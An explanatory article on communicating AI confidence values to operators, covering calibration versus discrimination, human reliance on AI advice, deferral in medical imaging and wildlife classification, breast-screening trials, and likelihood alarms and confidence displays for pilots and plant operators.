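# Communicating machine uncertainty to the people who rely on it

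## From a model's estimate to a person's decision

Many AI systems can estimate how likely their own output is to be wrong. Communicating machine uncertainty means giving that estimate to the person who relies on the output, in a form they can use. An *operator* is anyone who relies on a machine's output or supervises it, such as a pilot monitoring automated flight systems, a doctor reading scans with the help of software, or a person asking a chatbot a question. A *confidence value* is the machine's stated or computed probability that a particular output is correct. Several steps lie between a confidence value and a better decision, and a failure at any of them can prevent even an excellent estimate from helping the operator.

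In a study from the university hospital in Leipzig, *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) ran commercial software over 1,672 sets of X-rays from injured children. The software draws a rectangle around each suspected fracture and adds a question mark where its confidence is low. Three junior doctors used the same images to decide whether each child had a fracture, first without the software's marks and then with them. In an image of an eight-year-old girl's foot, the software put three rectangles around healthy bone. It added a question mark to two of them but not to the third, which was on a growth centre at the edge of the foot that beginners also tend to mistake for a fracture.

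Over the whole set, the software put a question mark on 90% of its false alarms, which gives a doctor some reason to read the mark as "look again here". The mark is less useful the more real fractures also got one. If most of them did, it helps very little in telling false alarms from real fractures.

### Where confidence values come from

An image classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the scores sum to one. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) warn against reading the top score as the chance that the answer is right. Developers train the model to pick the right answer, and that training does not guarantee that answers scored 99.9% are right more often than answers scored 95%. The model also has no way to answer "none of these", so a model that reads handwritten zip codes must still divide its whole score among the ten digits when given an image of a squashed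 bug.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the usual way of turning these into one confidence value for an answer of *m* tokens, the geometric mean:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right)$$

The geometric mean of three token probabilities, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, is 0.71. Multiplying them would give 0.36, and longer answers would score lower just because they have more tokens. Both scores depend on the wording as well as the facts. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them.

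Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and measure how often the most common answer appears. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), if that answer appears in six runs out of ten, the confidence value is 0.6. This method works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it gives a confidence of 1 to a mistake that the model makes every time. One can also show the model the question and its answer and ask for the probability that the answer is correct, which any chatbot user can do.

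Researchers disagree about whether stated numbers, token probabilities or repeated answers are the best measure of a model's uncertainty. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that favour each of the three, and shows that the ranking can depend on how it is measured, even for identical answers. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the tuning that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant may make token probabilities less reliable than stated numbers, but prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence from stated numbers. Anyone who wants to use a confidence value has to check it against a record of right and wrong answers.

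### Calibration and discrimination

That check covers two properties. Confidence values have good *calibration* when they match how often the machine is right, so that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination*, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the values separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. A model can have either without the other. Suppose three models read the same ten scans and all get the same seven right.

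| Scan | Diagnosis | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 99% | 40% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 99% | 40% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 95% | 40% |

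Model A attaches 70% to every diagnosis and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use its confidence to tell which diagnoses are more likely to be right. Model B discriminates perfectly but is terribly calibrated, because none of its diagnoses at 95% are correct. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) makes the same point with 100% and 99%. Model C is calibrated and discriminates fairly well. A common score for discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Model A gets 0.5, which is no better than chance, Model B gets 1 and Model C gets 0.86.

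Suppose a doctor has an 80% chance of being right on each scan and follows the model whenever its confidence is above 80%. With Model A, the doctor never follows the model and gets eight scans right on average. With Model C, the doctor accepts the five diagnoses given at 100% confidence and gets four of the other five right unaided, for an average of nine. With Model B, the doctor always follows the model and gets seven right, fewer than when working alone. A doctor who knew that Model B is wrong whenever it reports 95% confidence would average 9.4. Experiments with deliberately wrong confidence values can test whether real operators behave this way.

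Poor calibration misleads people, but developers can often correct it after training by converting the model's numbers into better-calibrated ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that discrimination is harder to improve and typically requires changes to the model or its training. Converting the numbers in Model A's column can't improve its discrimination, because the column contains only one number.

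Servajean and Servajean measured how far current language models' confidence ratings fall short of using all the information behind their answers. A model has more information for rating its own answers when a task is easy for it, so raw discrimination scores overstate how well it rates them. The researchers therefore used a ratio from psychology. The denominator, *d′*, measures how well the model's answers tell two categories apart, and the numerator is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information. Three 2025 models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, each did three tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Every ratio fell between 0.5 and 1, so the ratings were informative but could have been more so.

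A single confidence value also combines two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, for instance because its training data included no X-rays of a child this young. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome itself, such as whether a cracked bone will shift in the coming week, and more training data would not remove it. Researchers have also tested whether showing operators which kind they face helps them.

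### The chain from estimate to action

Before a confidence value can improve a diagnosis, the software has to compute and report it. The doctor then has to notice it, understand it, weigh it against their own view and act on the result. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

A model's confidence estimate can be unreliable when a scan differs from those in its training data. Rudner and Toner describe a diagnostic model trained on images from one hospital's equipment and then used with another hospital's equipment. Its diagnoses may be wrong at the second hospital, and no known method guarantees that its confidence will drop when they are.

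A model's uncertainty estimate can't inform a doctor's decision if the product doesn't display it. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues tested a mammogram model that outputs a probability of cancer and, separately, an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. They wanted both because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone doesn't always show how far to trust it. Verboom hopes that commercial products will include such an estimate, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

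A doctor can miss or misread a value even when it is on the screen. At the end of a night shift, a doctor may see the rectangle but miss the small question mark beside it. Ziegner and colleagues counted every finding with a question mark as a fracture when they scored the Leipzig software, but a resident could just as easily take the mark to mean "probably nothing".

The evidence is better on how people weigh a model's estimate against their own judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without a model's disease probabilities. The model was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved with the probabilities where the model's confidence was high and got worse where it was low.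 The radiologists adjusted their estimates towards the model's, but not far enough, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray.

To weigh another opinion against their own, a person needs a fair idea of how good each one is. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the data from this experiment to compare each radiologist's average self-confidence with their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. That is as large as the average gain in Martin's analysis, from 90.1% to 90.6% correct. The link is only an association, and it is not statistically significant in several of the smaller subsamples Martin checked.

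The benefit of an uncertainty estimate can still be lost when someone has to act on it. As Rudner and Toner observe, a doctor would want to treat a patient with a 30% chance of eye disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, though a yes-or-no classifier would label both healthy. Even if the model reports these probabilities, both patients will go home without a second scan if the clinic has no appointment free for one.

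### Answer, advice, answer again

Researchers mostly use a two-step design to study how people respond to a machine's estimate. A person answers a question alone, often with a rating of self-confidence, then sees the machine's answer, perhaps with a confidence value, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and found this design in 20 of them. In a one-step design, people see the advice from the start, so researchers cannot tell who changed their mind.

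Li and Steyvers used the two-step design to isolate the effect of discrimination. In each of 100 rounds, their 110 participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots and named the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence value from 0 to 100, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct colour. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. Four of the AIs were right in 66% of rounds and differed only in discrimination. Participants' final accuracy was 67% with the AI whose AUC was 0.5 and 78% with the one whose AUC was 0.99. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but also had an AUC of 0.99, and people who worked with it also reached 78%. A less accurate adviser can therefore be the better one, provided its confidence values show when to ignore it. Unlike the Leipzig residents, these participants had feedback after every round,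 which taught them how much to trust the confidence values.

In this design, people may change their second answer because of the advice or simply because they looked again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents grade 112 mammography exams for suspicion of cancer, then grade them again four weeks later with an AI's output and their own first grades in view. The residents changed the grade in 9.7% of readings and their self-confidence in 19.2%. No group reread the images without the AI, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it is unclear how many of those changes the AI caused. The Leipzig study has the same gap. Agarwal and colleagues addressed it in part of their experiment by having radiologists read each case both with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. Another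 limitation is that 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices, and seven only simulated the AI.

### Reliance, too much and too little

*Reliance* is acting on the machine's output. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may trust software but never look at its advice, or distrust it but have to use it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human's own. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. A doctor who diagnoses a fracture, sees the software mark the same place and repeats the diagnosis may have ignored the software completely.

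A level of reliance leaves open whether the operator relied on the right occasions. *Over-reliance* is accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the two-step experiment they look like this:

| First answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | Name |
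|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |

Researchers disagree about cases outside this table, such as a fracture that both the doctor and the software miss. Under a broad definition, the doctor has over-relied by accepting a wrong output. A narrower definition covers only how people settle disagreements with the software, so it excludes this case. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the broad definition and ten that used the narrow one, so rates of over-reliance from the two groups are not directly comparable. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) had already remarked that the literature does not define appropriate reliance well.

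The Leipzig residents diagnosed 87.5% of the children correctly before they saw the software's marks and 90.1% afterwards. They corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and gave up a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 points. They corrected about a third of their initial errors and gave up fewer than one in fifty of their initially right answers. The losses still cancelled more than a third of the benefit, because the residents had started with many more right answers than wrong ones. In the cases where they changed their minds, their initial self-confidence had been low, averaging between 1.4 and 2.1 on a four-point scale.

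## Whether an estimate nobody sees is worth anything

A confidence value that never leaves the software seems useless to a doctor. The argument for that view is short:

1. An estimate has value only if it changes what someone does.
2. The operator decides what to do.
3. The operator cannot act on an estimate that never reaches them.
4. So an unreported estimate has no value.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but the operator does not always decide, because machines can act on their own estimates. The requirement that an estimate change an action also rules out many estimates that operators do see.

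### What an estimate is worth

Suppose a machine and a doctor diagnose the same 100 scans. The machine reports high confidence on 50 of them and is right on 95% of those. It reports low confidence on the other 50 and is right on 65%. The doctor alone is right 75% of the time in each group.

| Policy | Right on 50 high-confidence scans | Right on 50 low-confidence scans | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
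| Doctor decides every scan alone | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Doctor accepts every diagnosis | 47.5 | 32.5 | 80 |
| Doctor accepts only high-confidence diagnoses | 47.5 | 37.5 | 85 |

Without the confidence values, the doctor does best by accepting everything, which gives 80 right diagnoses per hundred scans. With them, the doctor can get 85.

Now suppose the doctor is right on only 60% of the low-confidence scans. Diagnosing those scans without the machine would give 30 right diagnoses, fewer than the machine's 32.5, so the doctor should accept all of the machine's diagnoses, and the best score falls back to 80. The confidence values are as good as before, and the doctor sees and understands them, but they add nothing because they don't change the decision.

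In general, if there are $n_k$ scans at confidence level $k$, and the machine and the doctor are right on fractions $m_k$ and $h_k$ of them, the values are worth

$$V = \sum_k n_k \max(m_k, h_k) - \max\left(\sum_k n_k m_k,\ \sum_k n_k h_k\right)$$

The first term is the score from choosing the better judge at each confidence level, and the second is the score from choosing one judge for all the scans. The difference is zero whenever the same judge is better at every level.

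The doctor in the first example benefits from *complementarity*, which means that person and machine err on different cases, so each can correct the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar idea, the marginal value of an AI, which is how much a person's decisions improve when the AI's information is added to what they already know. An AI that helps novices can add almost nothing for an expert. Making it more accurate may not help the expert if it only gets better at things the expert already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people's performance improved more with AI models that supplied more of the information those people lacked.

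In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 participants predict people's incomes with advice from an AI. The participants were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the AI about 75%. Displaying the AI's confidence helped participants match their trust to its reliability, and they followed high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones. But their decisions did not improve. The researchers attributed this to a lack of complementarity, since participants also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low and so had no better answer when they rejected a doubtful prediction.

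Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found a similar overlap with a very different task. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, using only photographs on which a model's confidence was low. Without seeing the model's answer, people were right on 66% of the photographs it classified correctly and on 51% of those it got wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

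Complementarity matters less when there is a third option besides accepting the machine's answer and deciding alone. Suppose the clinic can afford a definitive second test for 50 of the 100 patients. If it chooses them at random, it gets all 50 of those diagnoses right and 80% of the others, for a total of 90. If it tests the 50 patients with low-confidence diagnoses, the total is 97.5. Using the confidence values adds 7.5 correct diagnoses, even with the doctor who is right on only 60% of the difficult scans. That doctor never has to see the values, because the clinic's booking software could use them to schedule the tests.

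### When the machine acts on its own estimate

The booking software shows that the operator doesn't always decide. A self-driving car can slow down when its confidence about an object ahead drops, and its passenger doesn't need to see a number. A scanner can take another image, and a chatbot can ask a question or abstain (give no answer). A machine can also hand a case to a person instead of answering it, which is called *deferral*.

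Bondi and colleagues trace the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Their own version is simple. The model gives each photograph $x$ a score $m(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. Scores near either end are usually reliable, so the system defers photographs whose scores fall between two thresholds:

$$\theta_1 \le m(x) \le \theta_2$$

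The researchers set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values on photographs that people had already labelled. They kept the pair that made the combined system most accurate without sending people more than a set share of the photographs. This method accounts for human accuracy as well as the model's. A rule that deferred every low-confidence scan to the doctor with 60% accuracy would lose 2.5 correct diagnoses per hundred scans.

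The system deferred about 1% of the Serengeti photographs to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred. The researchers estimated that people would spend at most three hours a month checking the deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours to check every photograph.

A fixed rule can also make better use of confidence values than people do. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 20 people ten visual puzzles each, with an AI's answer and its probability for every option. The AI was right on six of the ten, and the participants got 60.5% right. The researchers then applied a rule to the same data, taking the AI's answer when the gap between the two highest probabilities was large enough and keeping the person's answer otherwise. This scored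 69.5%. The rule did better because it accepted 95% of the AI's right answers, where people had accepted 76%, though it corrected slightly fewer of the wrong ones.

That comparison doesn't show that the probabilities could have stayed hidden, because the answers the rule kept came from people who had seen both the probabilities and the AI's answer. A separate group got only 24.6% right without any AI, so the rule might have done much worse with unaided answers.

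Breast screening provides the largest tests of machines that direct cases to people. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which takes a lot of scarce staff time. Verboom's team in the Netherlands tested a strategy in which a model decides alone when its uncertainty estimate is low and passes the rest to two radiologists. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, reports that the model would have handled 38% of examinations alone. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled almost the same share of women for further tests. But the researchers used examinations from 2003 to 2018, so their result assumes that radiologists would read a mammogram passed to them by the model exactly as they had read it without one.

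A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a related procedure in practice, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity,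 and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which met the trial's standard for AI-supported screening being no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

MASAI shows that a machine's estimate can safely decide how much human attention a case gets. It is weaker evidence about the value of unreported uncertainty. The score measures the risk of cancer, not the chance that the software is wrong, and a score of 10 brings in a second reader because cancer is much more common at that score. The radiologists also saw every score in their worklists and beside the images, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of assigning readers from the effect of showing them the machine's output.

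A German system comes closer to deferral based on confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the system with 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tags examinations as normal when the model rates them highly unsuspicious, and leaves uncertain ones untagged for radiologists to judge. For highly suspicious examinations, it shows an alert only after a radiologist has called the images unsuspicious, when the alert could change the decision. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the AI and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so this comparison is less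 reliable than a randomised one.

The German radiologists still read the examinations tagged normal, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 on untagged ones. Normal scans may be easier to read, but the tag may also have led radiologists to look less closely when it was present and more closely when it was absent.

### What people infer from a handover

When researchers simulate deferral with old data, they assume that people handle a deferred case as if no machine had been involved. Bondi and colleagues tested this by varying what participants knew about the deferred photographs. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph and 61.9% when they also saw a note that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the note as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

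Showing people the model's uncertain answer made them less accurate. When they saw it without being told that the model had deferred, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Most people already agreed with the model's right answers, so seeing those helped less than seeing the wrong ones hurt. The researchers do not expect this pattern to hold for every task, but in theirs it was most useful to tell people only that the model had deferred.

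A similar message had a worse effect in a hospital setting. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Its three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, need different treatments, and a patient may have more than one. The clinicians treated three written cases without help, then six with an AI that rated each cause separately. For half the clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong ratings, and a few right ones, with the words "the model defers to you". The results for the causes with these ratings were as follows.

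| | No AI | Ratings shown | Ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings brought unneeded treatments back to about their usual level, but missed treatments stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong ratings. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

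Jabbour and colleagues suggest either that clinicians took the missing rating to mean that the disease was absent, or that the causes with visible ratings came to mind more easily. Before starting, every clinician in the deferral group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this apparently did not prevent the extra missed treatments. Experience with such software may help more, since missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used it and by only 2 among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

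The two experiments showed the deferral in different contexts. People answered only one question about each Serengeti photograph, so a deferral could only suggest that the question was hard. The clinicians saw the deferral beside ratings for other diseases, where it was easy to mistake for a "no". Telling them why the model deferred might prevent that mistake, and it would also help them choose what to do next. They could repeat a blurred X-ray, for example, or order a test to distinguish pneumonia from heart failure if the model rated them equally likely. Neither experiment gave people a reason for the deferral, so neither tested whether giving one helps.

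The remaining premise is that operators cannot act on an estimate that never reaches them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person tells an AI which puzzle piece to place but cannot see the piece it picks. With only the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and an expression of doubt to messages about wrong placements, participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

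Participants who could see the AI's board, however, caught errors about as well without expressions of doubt as with them. An operator who can check the work directly has another way to find mistakes. The 36% is also a best case, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong when they added the doubt. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty estimate to decide where to express doubt, the messages could do more harm than good, because that estimate barely distinguished right placements from wrong ones.

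An estimate is worth something only if it changes what a person or a machine does. Nobody has to see it if the machine can complete the action itself, as when a car slows down. But an operator who makes the decision and has no other way to check the machine's work has to see the estimate. If the machine hands a case over, the operator needs to know that it has done so and that a missing answer doesn't mean "no".

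## Alarms and live confidence displays in cockpits and control rooms

A pilot landing in bad weather has to fly the aircraft, watch the instruments and talk to the tower, which leaves little time to study a display of a computer's confidence. The pilot may miss a change on the display unless something draws attention to it, and engineers have long used alarms for this purpose. As *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* explains, people hear sounds from every direction and instinctively detect light and movement at the edge of their vision. This also makes a badly timed alarm harmful, because it interrupts the operator even during important work.

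### What a yes-or-no alarm leaves out

The simplest alarm either sounds or stays silent, even when its software computes a probability. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* (2026) describes a model that uses wearable motion sensors to recognise when someone is getting out of bed, which could alert nurses on a hospital ward. Its probabilities were close to calibrated, averaging 2.0% when 2.1% of the stretches of data were bed exits. Someone still has to choose the probability at which the alarm sounds.

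| Probability at which the alarm sounds | Bed exits caught | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 4.0 |
| 35% | 93% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 87% | 0.7 |

With the alarm threshold at 20%, a nurse hears the same sound whether the model's probability is 21% or 99%, and nothing at 19%. The alarm doesn't convey the probability that the model has already computed.

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they fear missed emergencies more than false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), this is why almost all safety-related workplaces have so many false alarms.

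### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, simulated an engine alarm that checks for a fault once a second. There is a fault on 1% of checks. The alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds falsely on 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The chance that an alarm is true is therefore

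$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17$$

In half an hour, the system makes 1,800 checks. It should catch nearly all of the 18 faults, but it would also raise false alarms on 5% of the other 1,782 checks, or about 89 times. Only about one alarm in six would be real. If faults occurred on 30% of checks, 89% of the same system's alarms would be real.

*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) provides a medical example. In a simulated deployment, 28.5% of the system's nausea alarms were correct. That is about three times the overall rate of worsening nausea (9.2%), so the alarms were informative, but about seven in ten were false.

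People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In a driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds once some were false alarms, even when the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies, however, found that drivers responded about equally often at different false-alarm rates. Reducing the number of alarms can help. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), care providers responded to a larger share of alarms when the thresholds on patient monitors suited each patient's condition.

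Ignoring an alarm that is false five times in six is often sensible, particularly when checking it means neglecting something else. But a yes-or-no alarm gives the operator no way to tell which warnings are real.

### Alarms with more than two levels

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested an alarm that uses colours or a synthetic voice to signal how probable the event is. Participants did a tracking task, keeping a moving marker on target, while monitoring a second display for a signal. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) summarises the results: when tracking was difficult, participants did better on the second task with the likelihood alarm, and their tracking was no worse. The extra information therefore seems to have helped people divide their attention without making the main task harder.

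Sorkin and colleagues also worried that such alarms may teach operators to ignore the weaker warnings, some of which are true. Bustamante and Bliss tested this with 30 students, who did flight-like tasks while an engine alarm sounded on a second screen. To answer an alarm, they had to leave the main task and look up the engine's temperature and pressure. Each student used two versions of the alarm. One gave the same signal for all 100 alarms, 18 true and 82 false. The other split them into 84 yellow warnings, 4 of them true, and 16 red ones, 14 of them true. The researchers told the students how likely each kind was to be true. The students' average response rates work out as follows.

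| | One kind of alarm | Yellow and red alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms answered, out of 18 | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms answered, out of 82 | 44 | 22 |

Students answered fewer alarms with the two-colour version but caught more faults, especially when their workload was high. They still left about four faults unanswered per session, the same number that came with a yellow warning.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 participants did subtractions to order chemicals while a monitor checked containers for defects. After an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, based only on the alert. All three systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

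| System | Alert | Number | Share that were true | Number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alert levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alert levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Each additional alert level reduced the number of wrong decisions, mainly because participants made fewer needless repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer defects. With three levels, they ignored almost every yellow alert, although about six of the 34 containers that triggered one were defective. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that participants may have treated yellow as "normal". In that case, a single alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well.

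Ignoring the yellow alerts was also the best way to score points in this experiment, because a missed defect and a needless repair both cost two points. If $p$ is the chance that an alert is true, an operator should act when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of acting needlessly and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a miss. With equal costs, the operator should act above 50%. If a miss is ten times as costly, the cutoff falls to 9%, and even the alerts that are true 18% of the time deserve a response. So whether it is dangerous to ignore weak warnings depends on what a miss costs, and operators need to know that cost as well as the probability.

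Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from an additional alert level. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. The alerting system either used one alert for every predicted conflict or added an amber or spoken alert for borderline cases. In the first experiment, tracking errors were about 7% larger with the additional level, and pilots detected conflicts no more accurately.

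The difference from the engine experiment may come from how common the events were. About half of the aircraft in the traffic task were on a conflicting course, so the single alert was already right 78% of the time. The stronger alert in the two-level version was right only slightly more often, at 81%. In the engine experiment, splitting the alarms raised the share that were right from 18% to 88% for the red ones. Pilots also found the borderline cases hard to judge, so their own judgment could add little when an alert marked one.

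In their second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alarm's threshold, so it gave more false alarms but missed fewer conflicts. The pilots tracked more accurately and detected conflicts better. The researchers attribute the better tracking to pilots having less need to keep checking the traffic display, because they could trust the alarm's silence more. However, about 70% of the alarms were still true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit where events are so rare that most alarms are false.

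### Overall reliability and confidence in the case at hand

Alarms warn operators that something may be wrong with an engine or a patient. A decision aid also gives advice, so operators need to know when that advice may be wrong. Nadine Sarter, who studies how pilots work with automation, and her colleagues examined this with an aid for handling ice on an aircraft. They found that accurate information from the aid helped pilots, but with inaccurate information pilots did worse than with no aid. The harm was greatest when the aid recommended actions instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

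McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a live confidence display could reduce this problem. They split 30 instructor pilots into two groups of 15. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moves like an aircraft, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw continual updates on the aid's confidence, including how it had changed over time.

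The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing (a stall is a loss of lift that can make an aircraft drop). They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports that the overall reliability was 70%, and that the group that knew only this figure made twice as many errors on the main task and was more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when their workload was high.

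An aid that is right on 70% of approaches would be wrong on about eight out of 28. Like Model A's 70% on every scan, the figure provides no discrimination, so it does not help a pilot find those eight. The overall figure can help a pilot decide whether to use the aid, but deciding whether to follow it on a given approach requires a confidence figure for that approach. If a pilot has followed the advice and the aircraft does not recover, the updated display also gives the pilot a reason to doubt the advice, which may explain why the second group reversed more of their decisions.

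McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as an accurate prediction of the aid's own accuracy, so the result shows how a good confidence value can help. A real aid may not be able to predict its accuracy that well. The display also combined current confidence with its recent history, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped more.

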